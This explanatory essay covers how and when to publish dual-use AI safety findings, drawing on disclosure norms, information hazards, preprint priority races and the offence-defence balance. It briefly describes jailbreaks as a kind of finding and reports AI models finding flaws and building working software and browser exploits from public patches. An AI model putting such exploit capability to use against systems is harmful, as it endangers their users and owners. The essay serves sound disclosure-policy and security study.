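# When and how to publish AI safety findings that could be misused: preprints, priority and disclosure

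## What a dual-use safety finding is and how it reaches the public

A dual-use finding is a research result that helps people protect against a harm but could also help someone cause it. AI safety research produces many of them, because much of it consists of showing that an AI model can do something dangerous or that its safeguards fail. Researchers have good reason to publish these findings quickly. Defenders need the warning, and scientists give priority, meaning the credit for a discovery, to the team they recognise as first. A team loses some of that credit if it is scooped, meaning that a rival publishes the same result first. But attackers can read a paper on the day it appears, whether or not anyone has prepared a defence.

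On 5 December 2026, the competing AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics, so a software patch can't fix them. The remedy is to replace the affected systems with post-quantum cryptography, a newer family of methods that rests on different mathematics and should also withstand quantum computers. These methods already exist, but installing them everywhere takes years. American and British authorities had set the start of 2031 as their goal for the change, according to WSVN's *Tech companies back US call to upgrade digital security systems*, and the two companies now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. The US National Security Agency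 (NSA) warned in a release covered by CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data in the hope of reading it later.

The companies told the US government about the weaknesses, consulted it on what to disclose and when, and then made public little more than the fact that the weaknesses exist. They withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which company was first or how far the two discoveries overlap. According to the statement, American laboratories are not the only ones doing research, so neither company can count on the secret lasting. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, the cryptographer Goldwasser (2026) likewise warned against assuming that a handful of AI laboratories can contain a mathematical discovery.

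### Five kinds of finding

The type of finding determines who can act on it and whether a fix is possible. One type is a measurement of a model's dangerous ability. A score on a set of hacking exercises is a typical example, and the cryptographic testing at Anthropic and OpenAI began as another. There is no flaw to fix, but the developer can delay release, restrict who uses the model or train it to refuse certain requests. The developer loses these options once it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, because anyone can then run and alter a copy. An attacker learns little from a score alone beyond which model to try.

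A jailbreak is an input that makes a model give help its safeguards should refuse. Anyone with an account who learns of it, including an attacker, can use it the same day, but only the developer can change the model or the filters around it. The fix is usually partial because blocking the reported wording is much easier than blocking every variation.

When a model finds a flaw in other people's software, it is clearer who does what. The software's maintainers write a patch, and everyone who runs the software installs it. A full repair is normally possible, and the risk is that attackers exploit the flaw first. In October 2026 two members of an OpenAI-led cyber-defence consortium independently found a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language that underpins tens of millions of web applications. Its details leaked more than 12 hours before the patch was due, according to Hindustan Times'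 *Is the internet still safe?*. Such independent discovery is no longer rare. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* describes how Himanshu Anand, a security analyst at the internet company Cloudflare, reported a flaw in an online shop that April and learned that he was the eleventh person to do so in six weeks. Anand worries about how many others had found it and kept quiet. The weaknesses in internet cryptography are also of this kind, although no one maintains the underlying mathematics.

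Other findings concern no particular product. Some demonstrate a new kind of threat by showing that something once hard, such as making convincing fake video, has become practical. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of companies, universities and civil-society groups, used fake video as an example of where the usual practices of computer security fail. The weakness is in human eyesight, so it is unclear whom the researchers should tell. They could alert people who work on detecting fakes, but anyone can claim to do that work, and vetting the claims takes effort and invites complaints of gatekeeping. Finding the right people without announcing the threat is also hard. Nobody can issue a patch, so defenders can only adapt, by using detection tools or making viewers more sceptical.

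Finally, a dataset or tool can be hazardous in itself. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, a language model that wrote coherent paragraphs, for fear that people would use it for misleading news, impersonation and spam. *Artificial Intelligence Research Needs Responsible Publication Norms* (Crootof, 2019) recounts how OpenAI released a small version at once and a larger one in May, and shared the two largest with selected partners who were working on countermeasures. The people who hold the files can restrict a finding like this, but only before release, because, as Crootof notes, researchers can always release something later but can never call it back. They also lose that control once someone else builds the same thing. Connor Leahy, an independent programmer, reproduced the largest GPT-2 within months and planned to publish it, but decided not to, to help establish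 a norm of restraint.

### Routes to publication

Publication routes differ in speed and in who reads the work first. The times given here are rough estimates typical of AI research.

| Route | From finished draft to public | Who checks it first |
|---|---|---|
| Preprint (a paper posted publicly, with a date, before peer review) | A day to a week | Moderators, who look at subject and form and do not test whether the result is right |
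| Conference paper | Four to eight months, with fixed deadlines | Usually three or more specialist reviewers |
| Journal article | Several months to more than a year | An editor and usually two or more specialist reviewers |
| Company report | Whatever the company decides | The company's own staff, and outsiders if it invites them |
| Social media | Minutes | Nobody |

AI researchers commonly combine these routes by posting a preprint at about the time they submit the paper to a conference, so the work is public before reviewers read it. Peer review may still catch errors, but it comes too late to keep hazardous information from becoming public.

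Company reports vary most, from a single paragraph to a full set of proofs. They include system cards, in which a developer describes a new model's tested abilities, risks and safeguards. On 30 November 2026, five days before the joint statement, Anthropic published separate papers on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind some of the new post-quantum standards. No journal had reviewed them, but the company had shown drafts to outside cryptographers and the US government. According to NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), three independent researchers who had read the main paper considered its attack completely impractical because the quantum computer it requires would need more atoms than the observable universe contains.

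News of a finding also gets out unofficially. Researchers learned of the lattice result after a workshop at MIT in mid-November, and by the end of the month people online were speculating that AI companies had broken modern encryption. In *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, the blogger thezvi quotes the mathematician Elliot Glazer, who blamed Anthropic and everyone else who had kept the secret for causing needless panic. His complaint is partly fair for the lattice papers, though outside experts presumably needed some of the delay to check that the attack was harmless. It is much weaker for the flaws in cryptography already in use, which prompted the NSA's warning two days after the papers came out.

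### The four parts of a result

An author can release four parts of a finding at different times: the fact that something is possible, the evidence for it, the method that achieves it, and the materials another person would need to repeat it, such as the code, data, trained model or exact inputs.

Anthropic disclosed very different amounts of detail in its two announcements. It published full papers and proofs for the lattice work so that others could test them, but announced the weaknesses in deployed cryptography without releasing technical evidence, leaving the public to rely on an official's word. *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse, chief technical officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which the NSA had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid and said it posed no immediate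 threat. OpenAI took a middle course with its first GPT-2 release. It described what the model could do, showed samples of its writing and shared a small version, but withheld the full model, the training code and key elements of the dataset.

Each part can be divided further. The Partnership on AI observes that code for training a model on a single graphics processor carries much less risk than code that scales easily to hundreds. It also lists ways to time a release. Authors can wait until defences are ready, release weaker versions first and watch how people use them, or announce a date in advance so that others can prepare. They can also tie publication to an event, such as another group coming close to the same result, or set a date to reconsider.

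Releasing one part of a finding makes the others easier to work out. The NSA did not name the algorithms at risk, so experts searched its statement for clues, which attackers could also do. Several cryptographers guessed P-256, a widely used standard in elliptic-curve cryptography. Within two days Google and Mozilla had announced plans to move their browsers away from it, according to CNA's *Google, Mozilla move to ditch widely used cryptographic standard after NSA warning*. Just over half of the website certificates issued the previous month contained a P-256 key. Mozilla said it had no inside information, and neither the NSA nor the two AI companies had confirmed the guess. One cryptography consultant saw no sign that anyone had a practical way to break P-256.

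Evidence that a flaw exists can reveal how to exploit it. In the PHP case, someone accidentally released a video demonstrating the flaw, and others used AI to reconstruct the exploit. A published fix can also reveal how to attack a flaw. Anand, the Cloudflare analyst, used a language model and the published changes from a set of security patches for React, a popular web framework, to build a working attack in 30 minutes. This used to take experienced engineers days. In May 2026, Hyunwoo Kim reported a flaw in the Linux operating system under an embargo, an agreed period during which those who know of a finding keep it from the public. The embargo collapsed before full patches were ready, when a developer who didn't know about the embargo found the flaw in a publicly visible code change, as described in iTnews' *Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*.

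Withholding the method and materials behind a result prevents other researchers from reproducing it and makes it hard for readers to tell a real danger from publicity. Some commentators accused OpenAI of exaggerating the risks of GPT-2 to attract attention. Crootof calls this the pretext problem, since a company can cite safety when its motive is to protect a product. Crootof answers that an organisation can explain what its system does and why it is keeping something back, then let others judge whether the reasons are credible.

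### Information hazards

The usual terms for the danger in each part come from *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Bostrom (2011). It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and causes harm or enables someone to cause it. Three of the many types Bostrom lists matter most for publication.

A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, working materials, or a method written out fully enough to follow. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared person needs. Showing that something is possible can also make others more likely to attempt it and succeed. The fact of a discovery can therefore be hazardous even when researchers withhold everything else. In the cryptography case, the two companies and the government released the fact anyway.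 Without it, defenders would have had little reason to hurry through an expensive migration.

Material that is already public can still create an attention hazard. Attackers must search among countless possible targets, so pointing to a promising one saves them work. P-256 was publicly known, and the NSA had dropped it from a list of recommendations in 2015, but the guesswork of December 2026 drew new attention to it. Bostrom adds that clumsy secrecy can also draw attention, because an adversary who notices an attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable.

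Bostrom acknowledges that his typology lists ways information can do harm but does not estimate how common or serious they are, or weigh them against the benefits of knowing. Calling a paper an information hazard therefore does not settle whether to publish it.

### "Responsible" and "coordinated" disclosure

AI researchers borrowed their terms for disclosure from computer security, where people had long argued over who should hear of a weakness first. Most software companies used "responsible disclosure" to mean that the finder of a flaw told only the vendor until the vendor had issued a patch. Supporters of "full disclosure" published all the details immediately to make vendors act faster. Each side believed that its approach kept users safer, but the term "responsible disclosure" suggested that full disclosure was irresponsible.

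In Microsoft's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2010), Katie Moussouris proposed retiring the word "responsible" because people interpreted it so differently. The change also allowed finder and vendor to release details before a patch was ready if attackers were already using the flaw, a condition that many independent observers can verify. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), which has long handled reports of software flaws, also prefers "coordinated". Its staff object in *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* that "responsible" is vague and leads people to judge who is good or bad instead of solving the problem, though they otherwise treat the two terms as synonyms. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure now means reporting a flaw privately to those who can fix it, then publishing after an agreed or fixed period. CERT/CC's *Why this guide* reduces the process to repeatedly asking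 what to do with the information and who else to tell, until there is nothing left to do and no one left to tell.

The older phrase, "responsible disclosure", is still in use. Goldwasser used it in December 2026, when arguing that caution about disclosing a discovery is different from slowing discovery itself. During the dispute over GPT-2, the machine learning researcher Stephen Merity complained that the field had no consensus on what responsible disclosure meant. "Coordinated disclosure" is more exact when there is a vendor to coordinate with. OpenAI had no such vendor for GPT-2 in 2019, because the concern was that machine-written news might deceive the general public.

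## How preprints settle priority and what being second costs

Coordinated disclosure requires a researcher to delay publishing a finished result, and a rival may publish first. The sociologist Robert Merton explained in 1957 that scientists mind this so much because, once they publish a discovery, anyone can use it and they keep only the recognition for having found it. That recognition brings grants, promotion and prizes. The economists Hill and Stein (2025) point out in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* that basic discoveries are hard to sell, so credit has to motivate scientists where profit would motivate people in other fields. Credit also encourages scientists to share their results, since they get none if they keep them secret.

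It is hard to credit everyone who reached a result independently because, as the economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David explained in 1994, once a paper is out, a second team cannot easily prove that it would have finished without reading it. An early public record avoids this problem by showing when a team had the result. A team that holds a paper back for safety gives up that record, unless it uses cryptography to prove the date of the work without revealing it.

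### The preprint as a claim

In machine learning, the earliest public record of a finding is often a preprint. The field publishes mainly through conferences, which select for novelty, and a rejected paper has to go through review again at the next one. A preprint server such as arXiv gives the paper a date at the outset that its authors cannot change.

Until January 2024, the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs leading conferences on language processing, barred authors from posting preprints around the time of submission so that reviewers would not learn who they were. NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine learning conferences, provides a template for preprints that includes the authors' names.

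For *Everyone Else Does It*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 computing researchers, most of them graduate students or professors, about why they post preprints. Thirteen mentioned visibility and nine described posting as a norm of the field. It is less clear how many worried about rivals. Thirteen talked about how fast the field produces papers, but only three clearly described using a preprint as a time stamp. A fourth worried that a rejected paper would leave no proof that his team had done the work. Several also mentioned their careers, though the paper gives no total. One said that employers read unreviewed papers listed on a résumé, and that even one paper matters for a beginner.

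Another interviewee recalled two very similar preprints that appeared two days apart. He thought this happened because everyone in deep learning was thinking about the same things.

The fifteen interviews suggest that a researcher who delays a preprint gives up early readers, early citations and something to show an employer, as well as a claim to be first. They are too few to establish how common each motive is. The main drawbacks that interviewees saw in preprints were weak recognition, poor quality control and the loss of anonymity in review, not misuse of the findings.

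Early posting might also help a paper through review, for instance if reviewers recognise a famous author. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested this on 10,297 papers submitted to ICLR, another leading machine learning conference, between 2018 and 2022. They matched each of 1,486 papers posted online before the review deadline with a similar paper that was not, using 18 features such as topic, length and the authors' past citations. Before they allowed for quality, early posting appeared to raise the chance of acceptance by about 10 percentage points. But the early papers drew more than twice as many citations as their matches, which suggests that authors post their better work early.

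Elazar and colleagues therefore used later citations as a stand-in for quality, counting from the day each paper first became public. After this correction, the advantage fell below 4 points in seven of nine versions of the analysis, and in four versions it was not statistically significant. They found no evidence that famous authors or those at highly ranked institutions gained more than others.

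An author who delays a preprint therefore probably loses little in review, but this does not show whether the delay affects priority. The correction assumes that early posting does not attract citations, so it cannot detect "flag-planting", in which authors take credit for an idea by posting it while others with the same idea wait for review. Elazar and colleagues considered flag-planting plausible but knew of no study that had demonstrated it. The belief that a preprint secures credit rests mostly on custom and researchers' self-reports.

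### What second place costs

The best measurements come from structural biology, where teams work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Journals require these teams to upload each structure to a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, before publication. The archive records the deposit date but hides the structure, even from the journal's reviewers, until the paper comes out, usually two to six months later. If no paper appears, the archive releases the structure after a year.

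Hill and Stein used these two dates to identify races. A team that deposited its structure before a rival's structure of the same or a very similar protein became public must have finished without the rival's help. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving about 5% of all projects.

In one race, a team at Leiden University collected its data seven months before a team at the University of California, Irvine. The Irvine team caught up and deposited its structure on 27 March 2013, a week before Leiden. Irvine's structure became public in June and Leiden's in August. The Irvine paper appeared in *Science* and received 52 citations in five years, while Leiden's appeared in the less prominent *Journal of Molecular Biology* and received 39.

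Across all the races, the losing projects received 21% fewer citations over five years than the winners and were about 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. But they were published nearly as often, and they received 44% of the two papers' combined citations. Winners were somewhat more likely to come from highly ranked universities, but adjusting for such differences barely changed the results.

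Scientists expect being scooped to hurt them much more than it does. Hill and Stein asked 822 structural biologists to imagine that they had just finished a very promising project, and then that a competitor had beaten them with a paper in *Science*. The last column of the table covers the real races most like that scenario, where a team lost soon after depositing its structure and one of the papers appeared in a leading journal.

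| | Biologists' average guess | All the data | Most similar races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a rival publishes first | 27% | 3% | 8% |
| Chance of publishing anyway | 67% | 85% | 98% |
| Loss of citations | 59% | 21% | 14% |

Some of the gap in the first row may come from differing definitions, because a biologist may count a rival paper whose overlap the archive does not capture. The gap in citations is harder to dismiss.

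Most of the citation loss results from where the papers appear. When both papers reached ranked journals, the second paper received 16% fewer citations, but only 4% fewer when Hill and Stein compared papers within the same journal. Leading journals seldom accept a paper after a rival has published first, unless it is well advanced in review. Structures released within a month of each other showed no difference in citations, while a lag of about eight months was associated with a loss of about 50%. Some slower teams may have chosen to take longer, so the lag may not account for the whole loss.

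Teams that learned earlier that they had been scooped, after collecting data but before depositing a structure, could do more in response. They typically took another 1.4 years, added further structures and wrote more about what the protein does. Their citation gap was 28%.

Losing a race to publish hurts newcomers most. In the five years after losing, scientists received 20% fewer citations to their other work. The figure was 34% for those who had first published no more than seven years earlier, and 16% for veterans. Lesser-known laboratories also get less credit when they win. When a well-regarded laboratory beat a lesser-known one, it received 65% of the pair's citations, but when the lesser-known laboratory won, it received only 46%.

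### Racing and the quality of the work

Fear of being scooped can damage research even when nobody is scooped. Charles Darwin complained that naming a species after its first discoverer put "a premium on hasty and careless work". A companion paper, *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025), models this problem and tests the model on the same protein archive.

In the model, two scientists work on the same problem and neither can see the other's progress. Each decides how long to work before publishing. Hill and Stein (2024), in the working-paper version, write the value of a project to one of them as:

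e^(−rm) × P × Q(m) × [πa + (1 − π)b]

Here m is the time spent on the project, and P is its potential, or how much the field would value a perfect answer. Q(m) is the quality of the work, which rises with time but more and more slowly. The first term discounts later rewards at a rate r. The bracket is the scientist's expected share of the credit, where π is the probability of finishing first, a is the winner's share and b is the loser's.

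Working longer raises a paper's quality but lowers the chance of finishing first. If first and second place earned equal credit, the threat of a rival would not shorten the work. The larger the gap in credit, the sooner each scientist publishes and the lower the quality. Scientists also publish sooner, and at lower quality, when a rival is more likely to enter. Important problems offer larger rewards, so scientists invest more in trying to enter them, which makes those problems the most likely to become races. The model therefore predicts that quality will be lowest on the most important problems.

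The data fit this prediction. Hill and Stein estimated each protein's potential from what scientists would have known before starting, such as the type of protein and how much others had already written about it. Proteins at the 90th percentile of potential were 60% more likely to be part of a race than those at the 10th. Teams also finished them more than two months faster, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality on measures such as how well the proposed shape fitted the experimental data.

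Hill and Stein found a weaker link between a protein's importance and poor-quality work among government-funded groups, whose job was to map many kinds of protein and who cared less about publishing first. This would be expected if competition lowers quality, rather than important proteins simply being harder to solve. In a survey experiment across several scientific fields, researchers who were told that a project was highly competitive also expected to work faster and run fewer quality checks. In Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don’t Want to Get Scooped—and It’s Hurting Science* (2025), Hill said that with important work "the incentive might be to just get something out there first," even though one might expect people to take special care over it.

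Later teams repaired most of the poor structures, at an estimated cost of between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. Mistakes in publishing a safety finding are harder to repair. If a hurried paper wrongly reports that a safeguard works, people may rely on the safeguard before anyone corrects the error. If the paper reveals too much, no later paper can take the details back. A hurried team might also skip steps that don't help it claim priority, such as asking an outsider to read the draft for hazards. Neither study tested this, but the model suggests that the pressure to hurry would be greatest for the findings that most need care.

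### How far the results carry over to AI safety

A paper under embargo is much like a protein structure waiting in the archive. The work is finished, and the authors can only hope no one else publishes first. In that respect, the protein races are a good guide to what a safety researcher risks by waiting.

In other respects, Hill and Stein's findings on proteins may be a poor guide to AI safety. They think the penalty for being second may be higher for proteins than in more open-ended fields, because a protein has one correct structure and a second paper adds less. Two teams that measure a model's hacking ability will probably use different tasks, so the second paper can still add something new. A specific flaw in a piece of software is more like a protein, since the second report may add almost nothing.

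Structural biology is also unusually secretive. In Hill and Stein's survey, 80% of respondents said they rarely or never share findings before journal publication. AI researchers can see a rival's preprint at once, so a team that was nearly ready can follow within days, which should reduce the penalty for being second. But safety researchers often also want to reach journalists and officials, who may have little interest in a second paper on the same danger. The protein papers that came second also received fewer downloads and news mentions.

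Given the findings on reputation, independent safety researchers, such as students, stand to lose more than average if they wait while a well-known AI company works on the same problem. Staff at the company can probably wait longer, since their pay depends less on citations.

### What a delay costs

This illustration uses an invented rate of competition. Suppose rivals publish the same result at a constant average rate of λ per month. The chance that no rival publishes during a delay of d months is e^(−λd), so the chance that at least one does is 1 − e^(−λd).

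With λ = 0.1, which means one rival publication every ten months on average, and a delay of three months, the chance is 1 − e^(−0.3), or 26%. Multiplying by the measured penalty of 21% gives an expected loss of about 5% of the paper's citations. At the 59% penalty that biologists fear, the loss is about 15%. Other rates and delays give these results:

| Rivals per month (λ) | Delay in months (d) | Chance that a rival is first | Expected loss at the measured penalty | Expected loss at the feared penalty |
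|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 3 | 9% | 2% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 10% | 2% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 3 | 26% | 5% | 15% |
| 0.1 | 6 | 45% | 9% | 27% |
| 0.3 | 3 | 59% | 12% | 35% |

The measured 21% penalty is probably too high for short delays, because the average includes teams that trailed by many months. A team that waits three months can trail by three at most. It can shorten the gap by keeping the paper ready and posting it as soon as a rival publishes, provided the rival has revealed whatever the delay was meant to protect. Protein structures released within a month of each other showed no difference in citations. But the archive's deposit dates proved that the second team had finished independently, and a team that withholds an AI paper would need comparable proof.

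The calculation also leaves out the effect on a career. For a newcomer, a 26% chance of losing 34% of the citations to their later work is an expected loss of about 9%, which is larger than the expected loss on the paper itself. This may explain why a supervisor and a student see the same embargo differently.

AI assistance probably raises λ, because more people can attempt a given result and each can finish sooner. Nobody seems to have measured this effect on research papers. The nearest evidence from 2026 concerns software flaws. Himanshu Anand, for example, was the eleventh person in six weeks to report the same flaw in an online shop. If the ten earlier reports arrived at a steady rate, λ was about 7 per month, and the chance of someone else reporting the flaw during a one-week delay was roughly 80%. This is an extreme case, and finding a software flaw usually takes less work than completing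 a research paper. The cryptographic weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI found separately are closer to research results, but λ can't be estimated from them without discovery dates.

Faster research does not shorten an embargo if the embargo's length depends on how long defenders need to prepare. If AI doubled λ, the monthly rate at which rivals publish the same finding, from 0.1 to 0.2 while a fix still took three months, the chance of a rival publishing first would rise from 26% to 45%, and the expected citation loss from about 5% to 9%.

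### Rules that lower the cost of waiting

Some journals now accept papers from teams that came second. In 2018 the editors of *PLoS Biology* announced that they would consider manuscripts that confirm or extend a recently published study. Other journals offer a grace period after a rival's paper appears. Most of the measured penalty for being second comes from where the second paper is published, so policies like these could remove much of it if leading journals adopted them. However, one publisher would share its data with Hill and Stein only anonymously, because it feared giving public evidence that it publishes such papers.

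Machine learning conferences handle the problem with rules on concurrent work, which tell reviewers when to disregard a rival's paper. The ICLR 2026 reviewer guide reads: "We consider papers contemporaneous if they are published within the last two months." The submission deadline was 24 September 2025, so authors did not have to compare their work with any paper published at a peer-reviewed venue on or after 24 July. They also did not have to compare it with papers available only on arXiv, whatever their date, because ICLR does not count arXiv as peer-reviewed.

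This rule gives a team that delays publication for safety considerable protection against a rival's preprint, at least in principle. A reviewer who has read the preprint may still find the later submission less exciting, and the rule doesn't affect whom other researchers cite. The protection is weaker once the rival's work passes peer review. A team that waits three months before submitting to ICLR could fall outside the two-month window if a rival's paper appears at a conference in the first few weeks of that wait. NeurIPS expects some authors to wait anyway, since under its ethics code those who expose a security vulnerability should follow the system owner's disclosure procedures.

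## When publication helps attackers more than defenders

Rules on concurrent work reduce what a team loses by waiting to publish, but waiting protects people only if publication would do more harm than good, which is often not the case. For example, a warning that reaches thousands of system administrators and a few criminals may prevent far more damage than it causes.

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe wrote it after the dispute over GPT-2, which OpenAI had released in stages. They take the term "offence-defence balance" from international relations, where scholars use it to compare how easy it is to attack and to defend, and apply it to a piece of knowledge. They count only deliberate misuse and protection against it, not benefits such as economic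 growth and scientific progress, so a paper that does badly on their criteria may still be worth publishing.

### What decides the balance

Publication gives attackers little if they would have obtained the knowledge anyway, by making the discovery themselves or learning it from one another. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. Authors often add that another research group will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument, because every group could use it, and would have authors ask what decision they want the whole field to make. That is good advice where a field can agree on a norm, but it is harder for a lone team to follow when a rival's paper is due next week, since holding back would protect almost nobody and the team might lose priority.

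Attackers must also be able to use what they read. This depends on whether they follow the research and how much work they would still have to do after reading a paper. It also depends on whether they can use defensive knowledge to attack, for example by learning from a detector's design how to evade it. Publication therefore gives the most help to people who are skilled enough to apply a finding but could not have made it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range of ability the "Goldilocks zone".

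The range of attackers who benefit depends on what the authors release. A new insight mostly helps experts who had almost reached it. Code helps less skilled people, since experts could have written it themselves from the paper. The weights of a trained model help those who cannot afford the computing power to train one.

Defenders may also already know of the problem or be unable to act on a warning. A warning is most valuable when a system has many hidden weaknesses and nobody knows which one matters, and it adds little when there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many people start looking for a solution, whether a good one exists and how quickly it spreads. For example, the owner of a website can fix it for every visitor at once, but new door locks have to be fitted one building at a time.

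### Why the lesson from software may not apply to AI

Most of these factors favor publishing software flaws. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch usually removes the flaw completely, and many programs update automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding a software flaw on their own, because flaws are plentiful and easier to find than scientific discoveries. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that publishing software flaws is often good for security, at least once the vendor has had time to prepare a patch.

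The same policy can do harm in other fields. In 2003 the computer security researcher Matt Blaze published a weakness in the master-key systems that many offices and apartment buildings use. The only complete remedy was to replace the systems. Locksmiths accused Blaze of irresponsibility, although publishing was normal practice in his field. The imbalance is greater in nuclear engineering, where the blueprint of a uranium enrichment centrifuge helps someone build a bomb but does not help anyone defend against one.

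Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI misuse often resembles the problem with the locks more than a software vulnerability. AI systems imitate things people do, so attackers can use them to exploit social habits as well as computers. In 2019 criminals used synthetic speech to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, a useful habit that nobody can patch.

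Automatic detection offers only limited protection against fakes. Researchers at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes fake news, partly to develop a detector for it. When they used the detector to filter Grover's output, the articles that got through were harder to detect, unless the detector had trained on many such articles. A detector for fake voices would have to monitor people's calls and would sometimes flag genuine voices.

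The defenders are also often large technology companies, whose own researchers could probably make the same discoveries. These companies then learn less from publication than a moderately skilled attacker does. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

### The evidence from 2025 and 2026

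Since then, AI has changed the software side of the comparison. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review by researchers at the US standards agency NIST and two universities, compared claims about AI and software flaws with a decade of public records. The standard public catalogue gained 89,749 flaws in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. It credited 2.6 times as many different finders, and 70% of the credits went to people it had never credited before. Few entries name the tool used to find the flaw, so AI's share of the increase is unknown.

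Many more people can evidently find flaws for themselves, which weakens the case for secrecy, but more people can also turn published findings into attacks. GLM-5.3, a Chinese model with public weights, built attacks on six releases of the Firefox browser using only information that was public when each release came out.

Fixing flaws has not sped up to match. At the Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' reports to vendors, the annual median time from report to fix stayed between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026. Maintainers had fixed only 5% to 26% of the flaws that outsiders reported to them in bulk, compared with 58% to 94% of those from programmes that selected their reports carefully. The programmes differ in other ways, so selection may not explain the whole gap.

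Pesoli and Errico argue in *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026) that the bottleneck now includes checking reports, writing patches and shipping them, especially in open-source projects. The maintainer of curl, a data-transfer program built into a vast number of devices, writes in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that the project was under strain, receiving more than one security report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate.

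A patch also protects only those who install it. Lbath and colleagues cite a finding by the telecoms company Verizon that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of the flaws attackers were known to be exploiting in 2025.

Attackers do not yet seem to have gained much from the large number of findings. Among flaws that the US government lists as exploited within 90 days of entering the catalogue, the median gap between the two dates has been two to five days every year since 2022. The security firm VulnCheck identified 1,061 flaws that people had found with AI in the first half of 2026. Attackers had exploited 14 of them (1.3%), about the same share as for other flaws, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. Lbath and colleagues say that defenders may be keeping up with a larger number of more severe flaws,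 or that attackers may not yet be using AI on a large scale or in ways that the records capture.

These figures suggest that publishing software flaws favours defenders only where someone can fix the flaw promptly and users install the fix. The weaknesses in internet cryptography are digital and can be fully fixed, but the migration will take years. The speed at which a fix spreads therefore seems a better guide to whether publication favours defenders than whether the weakness is digital or social. Software records cannot be used to test the claim about faked voices and news, where there may be no fix to measure.

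Anthropic's restrictions on its Claude Mythos Preview model show how much time withholding can give defenders. In April 2026 the company gave the model only to selected partners because it was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. GLM-5.3 appeared four months later. In Anthropic's tests, it produced complete browser exploits in 12% of 410 attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos Preview. A vendor takes roughly four months to fix one reported flaw. The delay helped partners who used it to repair their software, but a similar delay would do little for a migration that takes years.

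### A simple model

A small calculation brings these considerations together. Suppose the finding causes a loss of 1 if attackers obtain it and nobody has prepared. If the authors withhold it, attackers obtain it anyway with probability q, so the expected loss is q. If the authors publish, attackers obtain it in usable form with a higher probability p, but defenders then prevent a fraction f of the loss. Publishing lowers the expected loss if:

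p(1 − f) < q

With q = 0.3 and p = 0.8, publishing is better if defenders can prevent 70% of the loss, because the expected loss is then 0.8 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.24, compared with 0.3 from withholding. If they can prevent only half, the expected loss from publishing is 0.40 and withholding is better. The two options are equal when the fraction of the loss that defenders can prevent is f = 1 − q/p, or about 63%.

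The table keeps p at 0.8 and varies the other two numbers. The last column uses Verizon's 26% as a rough figure for a flaw whose patch few people install.

| Chance that attackers get it anyway (q) | Share of loss defenders must prevent | If they prevent 70% | If they prevent 50% | If they prevent 26% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 88% | Withhold | Withhold | Withhold |
| 0.3 | 63% | Publish | Withhold | Withhold |
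| 0.5 | 38% | Publish | Publish | Withhold |
| 0.7 | 13% | Publish | Publish | Publish |

AI raises q by making independent discovery easier, which favours publication. But it can also raise p by helping less skilled attackers use a paper, and it lowers f if it leaves maintainers with more reports than they can handle, both of which favour withholding. An author therefore can't justify publication just by arguing that attackers would have found the flaw anyway.

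The model omits a third option, private warning, which is often better than the other two. If researchers tell only the vendor, who prevents 60% of the loss, and q stays at 0.3, the expected loss is 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, half the lowest expected loss from publishing. Even if the report leaks and q rises to 0.5, the expected loss is only 0.20. Private warning works only if there is someone to warn who can act.

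Publication also has scientific benefits, because other researchers can build on a result and find mistakes in it. If Anthropic had announced its lattice attack without publishing the papers, defenders might have spent money on a harmless problem. Wrongly believing that a safeguard works is worse, because a team that keeps its evidence private may never discover the mistake.

The longer researchers withhold a finding, the more likely attackers are to discover it themselves, so a finding worth withholding today may be worth publishing next year.

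### How often other people find the same flaw

For software flaws, researchers have tried to measure how often a second party independently finds the same flaw, which is close to q. Early estimates were low. In 2005 Andy Ozment examined Microsoft's security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 and found that just under 8% of the flaws had more than one discoverer. In 2017 the research organisation RAND studied flaws that their finders had kept private, and estimated that others rediscovered about 5.7% of them each year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4%.

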